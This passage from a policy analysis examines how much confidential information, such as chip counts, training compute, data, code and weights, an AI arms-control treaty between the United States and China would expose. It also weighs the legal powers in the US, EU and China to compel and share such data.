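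The rule has practical problems. A company can't explain why a fact is valuable without revealing some of it, so the national authority would have to hear claims in private, as courts do with sealed evidence. Large companies might claim that everything is secret and leave officials to sort through thousands of requests, unless baseless claims carried a penalty. Small developers have fewer lawyers, so a rule meant partly to help them could cost them more. The treaty could spare them by covering only the largest sites and runs.

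Military systems would be harder to include. California could exempt national security systems because its law protects consumers, but a treaty that exempted them would miss some of the systems that most worry the other side. Data on military systems would need a confidential tier regardless of what companies had to prove about their own data.

Both governments would also have to apply the rule equally strictly. If Beijing accepted every confidentiality claim from Chinese companies while Washington rejected most claims from American ones, American data would become public while Chinese data stayed secret. To guard against this, the two sides could list a few public items in the treaty itself, as the United States and Russia did with New START's three totals, and let companies make claims only about the rest.

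## How much each declared item gives away

A company that wants to keep an item secret would have to explain what a competitor could do with it, which depends on what competitors already know. Outside analysts publish estimates, with error ranges, of many of the largest data centres and of the leading developers' computing power, so a declaration does harm only where it improves on those estimates. Declaring the address of a huge data centre would tell competitors almost nothing new, whereas declaring training code would give away most of what the company knows.

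### Sites and power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how much outsiders can learn about a data centre without anyone's cooperation. The researchers start from news reports and building permits, then search satellite images for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses lack. They use the number and size of the fans to work out how much heat the equipment can remove, which is close to the power the computers draw. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From these, the researchers estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit.

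Epoch's researchers expect four out of five of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Stargate site in Abilene, six separate sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. But the estimates can be badly wrong. The team once put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can also hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. Competitors don't have to do this work themselves, because the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data centre activity based partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

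A rival firm would learn little from the location or power capacity of a very large site. It would learn more from a list of tenants, because Epoch AI often can't find out who uses a building or how much of it they rent.

A rival state would learn most from the smaller sites. Epoch's database covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, which explains some of the gap, but a complete national list would still include buildings that no outsider had noticed. The big sites can therefore be public, while the full list goes to the other state and only the treaty body gets the tenants' names.

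A site can safely declare its power capacity as a single figure, but its hourly power readings should stay at the site. Kimpson's detector could distinguish training from other work using the current drawn by one chip, and a rival with a site's hourly readings might be able to date the start and end of each large training run.

### Chips

A company's power capacity gives only a rough estimate of its chips, because newer chips do more work per watt. Using the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), 100 megawatts would run about 69,000 H100s, or about 48,000 of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, which do the work of 121,000 H100s. To narrow this down for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that each year the company added the mix of chips Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, which gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill by the going rental price gave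 1.64 million. If power capacity and the cloud bill independently lead to nearly the same number, keeping one of them secret protects very little.

Competitors make these estimates too. A leaked OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI treats that figure with some suspicion because OpenAI had an interest in it. Epoch's range for Anthropic is 842,000 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents. Its range for Meta's lab is wider, at 606,000 to 1.64 million, and its range for SpaceXAI is much narrower, at 551,000 to 700,000.

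An exact declaration would remove a twofold uncertainty about Anthropic, which would help OpenAI and any chip supplier negotiating prices. A rival government would care more about the type and origin of the chips.

### Subtracting one's own share

Publishing only a total, as the United States and Russia did with their missiles, protects companies' figures less well.

Suppose companies A, B and C have 3.0, 2.0 and 0.3 million chips, and the treaty body publishes the total, 5.3 million. B subtracts its own 2.0 million and learns that A and C have 3.3 million between them. C can't have fewer than zero, so A has at most 3.3 million, 10 per cent above the true figure. In the same way, A learns that B has at most 2.3 million, 15 per cent above the true figure. By comparison, Epoch's range for OpenAI runs from 28 per cent below its central estimate to 25 per cent above, and its range for DeepMind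 from 36 per cent below to 61 per cent above.

The New START totals didn't have this weakness. All 882 American missiles and bombers belonged to the same government, so no contributor could subtract its own share from the total to work out a competitor's.

Statistical offices have dealt with the problem for decades, because they publish sales and employment figures for industries with few firms. The US Census Bureau uses the p-percent rule, which Wang (2015), in *eConfidentiality*, sets out with a small example. Let T be the total, L the largest firm's figure and S the second largest. The office withholds the total if

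T − L − S < (p / 100) × L

The left side is what remains of the total after removing the two largest firms. If the second largest firm subtracts its own figure from the total, it gets the largest firm's figure plus this remainder, so the office wants the remainder to be at least p per cent of L. In Wang's example the total is 375, the largest firm has 250 and the second has 100, which leaves 25. With p set at 20, the remainder would have to be at least 50, so the office withholds the total.

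For A, B and C the remainder is 0.3 million. With p at 20 it would have to be at least 0.6 million, so the office would withhold the total. With p at 10 the minimum would be 0.3 million, which the remainder just meets, so the office could publish. How much protection a company gets is therefore a policy choice. Offices often keep p secret because a reader who knows it can sometimes work out a withheld total. For example, if the published figures show that the total lies between 80 and 120, and the reader knows that the office always leaves 20 per cent on either side, the total must be 100.

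Even p at 10 would be too lenient for AI. Statisticians who use the p-percent rule assume that B knows almost nothing about C beforehand, only that its figure lies somewhere between zero and twice the truth. But with satellite estimates available, B might know C's figure to within 40 per cent. In that case C has between 0.18 and 0.42 million chips, and A must have between 2.88 and 3.12 million, within 4 per cent of the truth. A stricter version, the pq rule, allows for this by counting only q per cent of the remainder, where q is how closely outsiders can already estimate a firm's figure:

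withhold if (q / 100) × (T − L − S) < (p / 100) × L

When q is 40 and p is 10, the left side is 0.12 million and the right side is 0.3 million, so the office withholds the total.

The American market is less lopsided than this example. The central estimates for the five developers total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and removing the two largest leaves 2.8 million. That easily passes the stricter rule, even with p at 20. If the errors in Epoch's estimates are independent, an exact total would narrow Google DeepMind's range for OpenAI by a little under a fifth. A national total of chips in use is therefore probably safe to publish, at least while five companies of broadly similar size account for most of it.

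A total reveals more about each company when it covers fewer of them. Suppose a treaty body published the number of chips that American cloud companies design for themselves, which are mostly Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Amazon has said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, so anyone could subtract roughly that amount and greatly narrow Google's range. The Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data* describes the simplest case, a county with two breweries, where each owner could work out the other's workforce from the total. With only two firms, nothing remains after subtracting the two largest, so the p-percent rule always requires withholding the total.

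Readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure from the others in the same table. If a statistical office prints 700, 400 and a blank, followed by a total of 1,475, readers can work out that the blank is 375. The office has to withhold a second entry, then check whether readers could recover that one from a different table. For a treaty, some of the other entries would be Epoch's published estimates, which no agency can withhold. If a state has three large data centres and satellite analysts have good estimates for two of them, publishing a total for the state comes close to giving away the third.

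### A worked training run

Training compute gives away more, because outsiders can't photograph it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second, for 90 days, and reaches 40 per cent of peak speed. The run then uses

100,000 × 10^15 × (90 × 86,400) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^26 calculations

This is about 300 times the level that Scher and colleagues' draft would ban, so only a looser agreement would allow it. The largest run that Epoch AI lists as known, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

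What a rival would gain from the official figure depends on what the developer had already revealed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes that large runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed. If the developer had published its chips and dates, an outsider could put the run between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^26 without any declaration. If it had published nothing useful, the estimate would fall into Epoch's least precise class, where the true figure may be 31 times higher or lower, here anywhere from 10^25 to 10^28.

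A rival can learn more from the figure by combining it with a public benchmark score. Epoch's researchers fit a curve for each benchmark, using models whose training compute they know, and then use the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. Suppose the curve gives 1.2 × 10^27 calculations for the invented model. The developer has declared a quarter of that, so it seems to have found a way to get the same result with less compute.

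The rival still doesn't know what the method is. The developer might have cleaned its data better, changed the model's design, or trained the model on a larger model's answers. The model might also do more computing when it answers, or the benchmark questions might have slipped into its training data, in which case there is no better method. Each possibility would send the rival's researchers in a different direction, and they can't tell from the compute figure which one is right.

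The signal is also noisy. If the curve is accurate only to within a factor of ten, which is Epoch's middle class, a developer with no special method would show a gap at least this large about one time in six. Several such gaps in a row would be more convincing. Knowing that a better method exists has some value to a rival, which can assign a team to find it instead of simply buying more chips. The rival avoids the risk of searching for something that doesn't exist, but it still has to do the research.

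A declared run also shows only part of a developer's work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most of this spending goes elsewhere, largely on experiments. The invented chips are about half as fast as an H100, so the run would have used only about 3 per cent of OpenAI's end-2025 capacity for those three months. If the treaty covered only runs above a high limit, most experiments would not be declared.

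The greater danger is in combinations. The formula that gives DeepSeek's training compute, six calculations per weight per token, also works backwards. If the same developer stated in a data summary that it had trained on 50 trillion tokens, a rival could divide:

3.1 × 10^26 / (6 × 50 trillion) ≈ 10^12

The model uses about a trillion weights for each token. Many developers keep this figure secret, and neither declaration contained it. The calculation assumes that the model processed every token once and that this stage of training used nearly all the compute, so the estimate might be too high, but it would be a good starting point.

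### What bands hide and a series reveals

Reporting in broad bands weakens these inferences. If the developer declares only that its run used between 10^26 and 10^27 calculations, the top of the band is close to the 1.2 × 10^27 that the benchmark curve implied, so the apparent fourfold gain can't be distinguished from error. If it also reports the size of its data in a tenfold band, the model's size can be estimated only to within a hundredfold range.

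As with chip counts, a band could hide a violation. Under a limit of 5 × 10^26, a legal run and one at nearly twice the limit would fall into the same band. Negotiators can avoid this by putting the edge of a band at the limit, since the other state mainly needs to know whether a run exceeds it.

Bands become less protective as reports accumulate. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer growing at that rate crosses a tenfold band roughly every 17 months. In the month when its reports move into the band above 10^27, a rival knows that the developer's largest run is close to 10^27. After the next crossing, the rival can calculate the growth rate too. Frequent reports would also show how often a lab starts large runs, which is one of Daley's worries about monitoring data.

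Published totals can also reveal the capacity of a single building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Chinese site building by building. The researchers concluded that Building 5 was running by 18 August 2026, partly from the coloured smears that moving fans leave in satellite images, and raised their estimate for the site from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. If China published a quarterly total for the surrounding region and nothing else opened there that summer, the increase would reveal the building's exact capacity. As Wang observes, each new release can affect the confidentiality of earlier ones, and the Census Bureau made 1,513 releases from its 2012 economic census. A treaty body would do better to publish totals once a year, after a delay.

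Another option is to add noise by changing each company's figure by a small random percentage before totaling them. The Economic Innovation Group explains that the errors mostly cancel out in large groups but protect the members of small ones. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) now forbids this method for statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It gives preference to rounding, ranges and grouping, and lets offices withhold figures only as a last resort. The order wouldn't bind an AI treaty authority, which could use noise in its published totals. The authority would have to apply the same random percentage to a company every time, because rivals could average out noise that changed with each report. Noise wouldn't work in declarations between states, because an inspector's count has to match the declared number.

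### Data and code

xAI's complaint against California covered what a rival firm could gain from a list of data sources. A rival state might look for other things, such as whether the developer had trained on its citizens' personal records, on documents stolen from its ministries, or on research about dangerous germs. The last of these may be exactly what a treaty has to check. The membership queries that Shen and colleagues describe could settle that without giving the other state the full list.

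A few pages of code may be enough to show a rival why one developer needs a quarter of the usual calculations, which the compute figure alone doesn't reveal. A competent team could probably use the idea within weeks. Baker and colleagues name models, data and code as the information that verification most needs to protect. A rival state could also search the code for security flaws, or for techniques that get more out of inferior chips. China would find those techniques particularly useful while American export controls last.

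Outsiders can learn something about a model's design from its behaviour. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports how long models take to begin answering very long prompts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the delay grew with the square of the prompt's length, while for Anthropic's Claude 5 it grew nearly in proportion. OpenAI's engineers could conclude that Anthropic probably handles long prompts differently, but they would have to work out how for themselves. A company could reasonably argue that a treaty should also let competitors learn that a technique exists, while the code that explains it stays on the company's premises and the treaty body holds only its hash.

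### Test results and weights

Developers advertise their scores on ordinary benchmarks, so declaring those scores gives away nothing once a model is on sale. Results from tests for dangerous abilities are more sensitive, especially before release. If a developer declared that an unreleased model had passed 70 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, competitors would learn that a strong new product was coming. A rival state would learn how good an attacker it might soon face. It might patch its systems, which would be a benefit, or speed up its own programme. Test transcripts are the most sensitive, because others could follow a record of how a tester got round a model's safeguards to do the same.

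The other state mostly needs to know whether the model passed the agreed tests. It could receive that result before release, and the scores could be published when the model is released. The questions and transcripts can stay at the site. It would also be wise not to give the same reader both an unreleased model's scores and its exact training compute, since calculating training efficiency requires both.

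A rival firm that obtained the weights would have the product, though it would still lack the data and code to build the next version. A rival state could remove the safeguards and use the model for its own purposes. Outsiders can't work out even approximate weights from satellite images or bills. The weights should stay at the site unless the developer has chosen to publish them.

### What each side has to lose

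Many Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so a treaty inspector can't leak them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of such open-weight models and notes that Chinese-made chips have begun to run popular models and train new ones. The leading American developers, by contrast, sell access to their best models and keep the weights and the methods behind them secret.

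The reverse is true of chips. American companies boast about their data centres, and when they hide a chip count, it is usually from each other. For China the count is a national concern, because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to it. Chinese companies advertise some successes with domestic hardware but have good reason to keep quiet about smuggled chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's statement that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, along with a leaked transcript from DeepSeek.

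ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. An exact figure would help American officials decide what to sell, since a number near the bottom of the range would suggest that their export controls were working and a number near the top would suggest that they were failing badly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. By ChinaTalk's central estimate, those exports would also more than double China's supply.

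Declaring the same items would expose the two countries unequally, because chip counts would mostly expose China, while code and weights would mostly expose American companies. China could ask to declare its computing power without saying who made the chips, which would hide how many were smuggled but still reveal its total computing power. The United States could insist that no code leave the site. Letting each side protect what it has most reason to hide may be a better basis for a bargain than treating every item alike.

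Some of the gap is visible without any declaration. Epoch AI estimates in *Publications* that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Beijing would reveal little by confirming that figure, but far more by declaring the small sites and the chips' serial numbers.

### A tier for each item

The OPCW's classes determine how people must handle a file, whereas these tiers determine who sees it. The tier assignments assume a treaty between two rival states, with a technical body that can keep exact figures from both.

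| Item | Public | Other state | Treaty body | Only at the site | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Address and owner of the largest | Full list | Tenants | Building plans | The full list could help an attacker choose targets |
| Chips | National total, if it passes the pq rule | Total for each site | Each tenant's share, types and serial numbers | The chips, for counting | Export-control enforcement; subtraction by tenants |
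| Power | Capacity of each large site | Capacity of the rest | Monthly use | Hourly readings | Rough conversion into chip counts |
| Training compute | Exact figure after about two years | Band, with an edge at the treaty limit | Exact figure | Training logs | Dates when a developer crosses a band; signs of a better method |
| Training data | General summary | Answers to agreed questions | Hash of the full list | The data and the full list | Size of the data, joined to compute, suggests the model's size |
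| Code | Nothing | Nothing | Hash | The code | Inspectors remember what they read |
| Evaluation results | Scores, after release | Pass or fail | Scores before release | Questions and transcripts | Early results hint at a coming product |
| Weights | Only if the developer publishes them | Nothing | Hash | The weights | Theft would be total and permanent |

Several of these placements are guesses about how much rivals would gain. The placement of site totals is the most doubtful, because when two tenants share a building, each can subtract its own share from the total to find the other's. For such buildings, the other state could receive a range instead of an exact count.

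### Measuring the leak

Supporters and critics of data exchange could settle much of their disagreement with an experiment. Companies would give a neutral group the true figures for data centres and training runs from a few years ago, since those details matter less now. One team of analysts would get only public information, including satellite images and Epoch's estimates. A second team would also get declarations in the proposed form, and a third would get a year's series of them. Each team would then estimate facts the declarations left out, such as each tenant's share of the chips, the size of the model, or the date of the next release.

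The key result is how much the declarations reduce the error. If they cut the typical error on a tenant's chip count from 40 per cent to 35, a company could hardly claim serious harm. If they cut it to 4 per cent, as in the example of A, B and C, the item belongs in a more restricted tier. Researchers could test the worked run in a similar way by giving two groups of engineers a benchmark score, telling one group the true training compute as well, and seeing whether that group found the more efficient method sooner. Epoch already checks its cooling model on a small scale. Where it has another figure for comparison, the model's predictions are between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

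Such a test would estimate only the minimum leak, since a real intelligence service also has intercepted messages and informers. With only a handful of leading developers, the teams would have few cases to work on, and companies might hand over only the ones that suited them. Somebody would also have to decide how small an error is too small, as the Census Bureau does when it chooses p.

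## Whether governments can compel the data and pass it abroad

A government can put an item in a tier only if it can get the item from a company, and it can send the item abroad only if its own law allows that. As of December 2026, the US government has weak powers to collect this data and almost none to send it abroad. The EU has stronger powers to do both for models sold in Europe. The Chinese government can collect nearly anything, but China's secrecy law makes it hard to send the data abroad.

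### What Washington can ask for

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, but they had not published it by September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to release the text. Most small and open-source developers had not seen it, and the signatories argued that this helped the biggest labs.

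The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing regime anyway, through a series of steps since April. Still, a formally voluntary framework gives a treaty partner little assurance that developers will keep complying.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Amazon and Microsoft, which own a large share of the world's AI chips, aren't among the six. An auditor could examine OpenAI's safety controls without learning how many chips it uses,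 so the audits may not produce any of the facts in a declaration.

The United States came closer to collecting those facts in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 calculations and any cluster capable of more than 10^20 calculations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Under that act, officials who disclose what a company has marked confidential can go to prison, unless the president has decided that national defence requires disclosure. Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule. The rule would not have required companies to report a cluster of a thousand H100s, which is enough to break the ban in Scher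 and colleagues' draft.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious current proposals. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on private verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors also want civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose an immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety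 Legislation* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a treaty would need. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models improve or on the "inputs" to developing them. Those inputs include chips and training compute, and CAISI could hardly enforce limits on either without data. But the bill has only one Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

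The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, shows how American legislators handle secrets. A developer could black out trade secrets in its public reports but would have to explain why and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. Incident reports would go only to officials with a specific need to know. An outside auditor could see everything relevant, though the developer could insist that the auditor read it on the premises without taking notes or copies. This arrangement is close to the tier in which training code never leaves the site.

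Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice said the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, and the president could still veto the bill. A formal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators.

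### What California and Brussels collect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a report on each new model, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. Developers can remove trade secrets from these documents if they describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and they must keep the full version for five years. The state doesn't automatically receive that version, but it does receive confidential reports of serious incidents, which SB 53 exempts from the state's public records law.

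A company challenging a requirement to report data confidentially would have a harder case than xAI has against California's training data law, because xAI objects to having to publish its data. But governments can't get a declaration of chips or data centres through SB 53 either, because it doesn't require companies to list them.

California may soon ask for more. The state has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

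The European Union's AI Act requires more information about training. A company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must keep technical documentation that includes the compute, training time and energy used, and give it to the European Commission on request. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and ask for access to the source code.

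A separate European energy law requires owners of data centres that draw 500 kilowatts or more to report their power and energy use every year to a European database, which publishes only aggregates. Neither this law nor the AI Act covers everything a treaty would. The AI Act exempts military and national security systems, and most research before a product reaches the market, so a lab could argue that the Commission has no power over a model the lab uses only internally.

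Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, officials may ask only for data they strictly need, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. The article also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with the other country guarantees adequate confidentiality. Europe could therefore share information about an American company's training compute with a third country under existing law, if it were satisfied with that country's protections. The United States has no equivalent clause for AI, and no bill or treaty in Washington would prevent Europe from sharing the information.

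### When a promise of secrecy becomes property

The American government may have to pay a company if it passes on a secret the company gave it. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research on its pesticides to register them for sale. Congress had changed the law on such data twice, and the Supreme Court held that whether the government might owe Monsanto compensation depended on which rules applied when the company submitted the data.

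| Date of the data | What the law told companies | The Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing specific about secrecy | No claim to compensation |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would not publish data marked as a trade secret, or use it for a competitor without consent | Disclosure or use could be a taking of property, for which the government must pay |
| From October 1978 | The EPA could publish safety data, and could use data for other applicants after ten years | No claim, because Monsanto knew the terms |

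From 1972 to 1978, the government's promise of secrecy gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation that its data would stay confidential, and the Constitution bars the government from taking property without compensation. After 1978, Monsanto knew the data might be disclosed and submitted it anyway in return for the right to sell its products.

If Congress passed a statute stating that a treaty partner would receive certain items, companies that filed them afterwards would have a weak claim. Data that companies had given earlier under a promise of secrecy would be more expensive to send. This may already be a problem with the White House's model reviews; outsiders who haven't read the framework can't tell what officials promised.

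Notice may not always be enough. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't demand part of a raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest, because selling raisins wasn't a special benefit like a pesticide registration. Training a model on one's own chips needs no licence either, so an AI developer could argue that its position is closer to the raisin growers'. In 2002 a federal appeals court also struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though tobacco companies had full notice. A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would strengthen the government's position, since approval to release a model looks much more like a pesticide registration.

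None of this lets a company block a transfer. The Court refused to stop the EPA's disclosures because Monsanto could sue for money afterwards. An AI statute could copy the pesticide law's protection against foreign competitors, which bars the EPA from knowingly giving a company's data to a business that makes or sells pesticides abroad unless the company consents.

### Leaks, records requests and subpoenas

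The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to reveal a company's trade secrets or figures such as its income unless the law authorises the disclosure. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, and the official also loses their job. A company can't sue under the act, though it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing a file unlawfully. Sharing such data under a treaty would need legal authorisation. A statute telling the Commerce Department to send chip counts to Beijing would provide it, but an informal understanding between two presidents, such as the one behind the present AI dialogue, probably wouldn't.

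Journalists, rival companies and foreigners can all request US government files under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but for decades courts usually required an agency to show that releasing such commercial information would cause substantial competitive harm before it could withhold it. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, in which a grocers' association fought a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much each shop took in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It left open whether the promise is necessary.

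The ruling protects an AI company's chip count well, provided that the company hasn't publicized it. But under a 2016 amendment, agencies must also foresee harm from a release before they can withhold data, and judges have differed over how much agencies must show. Data could also become public through the states, because the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, and each state has its own public records law. Congress could close most of these gaps by exempting treaty data from disclosure by name, as it did for chemical declarations, and by making the exemption apply to the states.

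Congress could still expose companies' trade secrets. Its committees can subpoena an agency's files, and a member who reads a trade secret aloud in the chamber is constitutionally immune from prosecution. Lau and colleagues describe Democrats preparing a long list of investigations into AI companies and chip sales, so a national authority's files would be an obvious target.

### Drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already shares trade secrets with foreign governments. Until 2012 it could not normally share a manufacturing secret abroad without the company's permission. Congress then allowed such sharing under conditions that an AI law could copy almost word for word.

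Before the FDA shares trade secrets with another government, its commissioner must certify that the government has the legal authority and a demonstrated ability to protect them. That government must also promise in writing not to disclose them unless the company agrees or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency. Even with these protections, the FDA may share trade secrets in only two situations. It may pass on what its inspectors found at a factory if the other government could have obtained the information itself and will use it only for civil regulation. It may also share information relevant to an investigation of a drug that could kill or seriously injure people.

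The FDA reached an agreement with the European Union in 2017 that lets European and American inspectors rely on each other's reports on most drug factories instead of visiting the same ones twice. A drug company that wants to sell in both markets loses little, because it would have had to admit both sets of inspectors anyway.

AI doesn't meet that condition. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so Beijing has no power to demand their code and no reason of its own to hold it. The commissioner's certificate would be even harder to get, because an American official would have to certify that China has demonstrated it can protect American trade secrets, and no secretary of commerce is likely to do that. The emergency exception is easier to apply to AI. It resembles the incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September, with secrets crossing the border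 only when lives are at risk.

### Tax reports

Tax offices routinely exchange much more data. A multinational with annual revenue of at least €750 million reports its revenue, profit, tax, staff and assets for each country where it operates. It files this country-by-country report once, with the tax office of its home country, which sends it to the others. China signed the multilateral agreement for these exchanges in 2016. The United States did not sign and instead makes separate agreements with individual countries, so that it can decline to send reports to a government whose safeguards it doubts.

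Under the agreement, tax offices can use the reports to decide which companies to audit, but can't calculate a tax bill from them alone. A country that does so has to give up the adjustment if the company's home country objects. This is a better model for AI than the OPCW's general duty of confidentiality, because it gives the injured side a specific remedy. If Beijing used a declared chip count to block a company's purchase of a Chinese supplier, the rules could require Beijing to reverse the decision.

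A country that suffers a leak must report it at once to the body that coordinates the exchanges, which informs the other countries. Any partner can then stop sending reports to a government that has seriously broken the rules, and data already sent must stay confidential even if the agreement ends.

In July 2019 a hacker copied records on about five million people from the Bulgarian tax agency, including some that other countries had sent. The records from other countries covered people's bank accounts, not companies' country-by-country reports, but similar safeguards apply to both. Switzerland withheld its data from Bulgaria in that year's exchange, and outside experts reviewed the agency's security.

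The threat of suspending data exchange is a good deterrent in tax matters, because a tax office that loses its partners' reports also loses revenue. It would work less well between the United States and China. If the United States stopped declaring its training runs after a Chinese leak, China would do the same, and neither could check the other's compliance. A government might therefore tolerate many leaks to preserve the treaty, even though they would harm its companies.

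### Audit papers in Hong Kong

The United States and China have one working arrangement for inspecting private companies' files. American law requires a public board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the auditors of every company listed on an American stock exchange. For more than a decade, China refused to let the board's inspectors see the auditors' papers on Chinese companies such as Alibaba, partly because the papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove about 200 Chinese companies from American exchanges if the refusals continued.

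The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board signed an agreement with Chinese authorities in August 2022. The board's inspectors worked in Hong Kong, chose which firms and audits to examine, and saw complete, unredacted audit papers. Chinese officials took part in interviews. Inspectors could view some information, such as personal data, but not take copies. In December 2022, the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. China then issued rules requiring companies to get approval before giving state secrets to an auditor, which moved the screening to an earlier stage.

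The two governments can therefore arrange managed access to company files, even with state secrets in dispute. China agreed because its companies wanted American investors. A treaty on AI would need to offer something of comparable value. The obvious candidate is access to American chips, but the US government least wants to give that.

### Why Chinese law worries foreign companies

American classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, so Anthropic's chip count is not an American state secret. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lists broader subjects, including economic development and science and technology. An official could classify a data centre's chip count under this law, and sending a classified figure abroad without approval is a crime. Since 2023 the revised Counter-Espionage Law has also covered unclassified documents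 and data related to national security. Foreign firms noticed when police raided the Mintz Group, an American due diligence company, a few months before that revision took effect.

Two further rules control ordinary data. Companies need a government security assessment before they export what the authorities call "important data". Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. A Chinese engineer who answered an inspector's question without clearance could break several of these laws.

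Foreign companies worry more about data entering China than about data leaving it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn of it secret. Chinese officials reply that the same law requires intelligence agencies to respect lawful rights, and that China doesn't ask companies to break other countries' laws. This reply would be more convincing if a company could contest a request in an independent court. The law would matter less under a treaty, because the Chinese government would already have the American declaration. No Chinese rule that foreigners could enforce would stop it from sharing the declaration with its intelligence services.

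Which office receives the data matters too. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which implements the chemical weapons treaty in China, also promotes the country's chip and AI industries. If it received American declarations, the officials who read them might be the ones who decide which Chinese labs to support.

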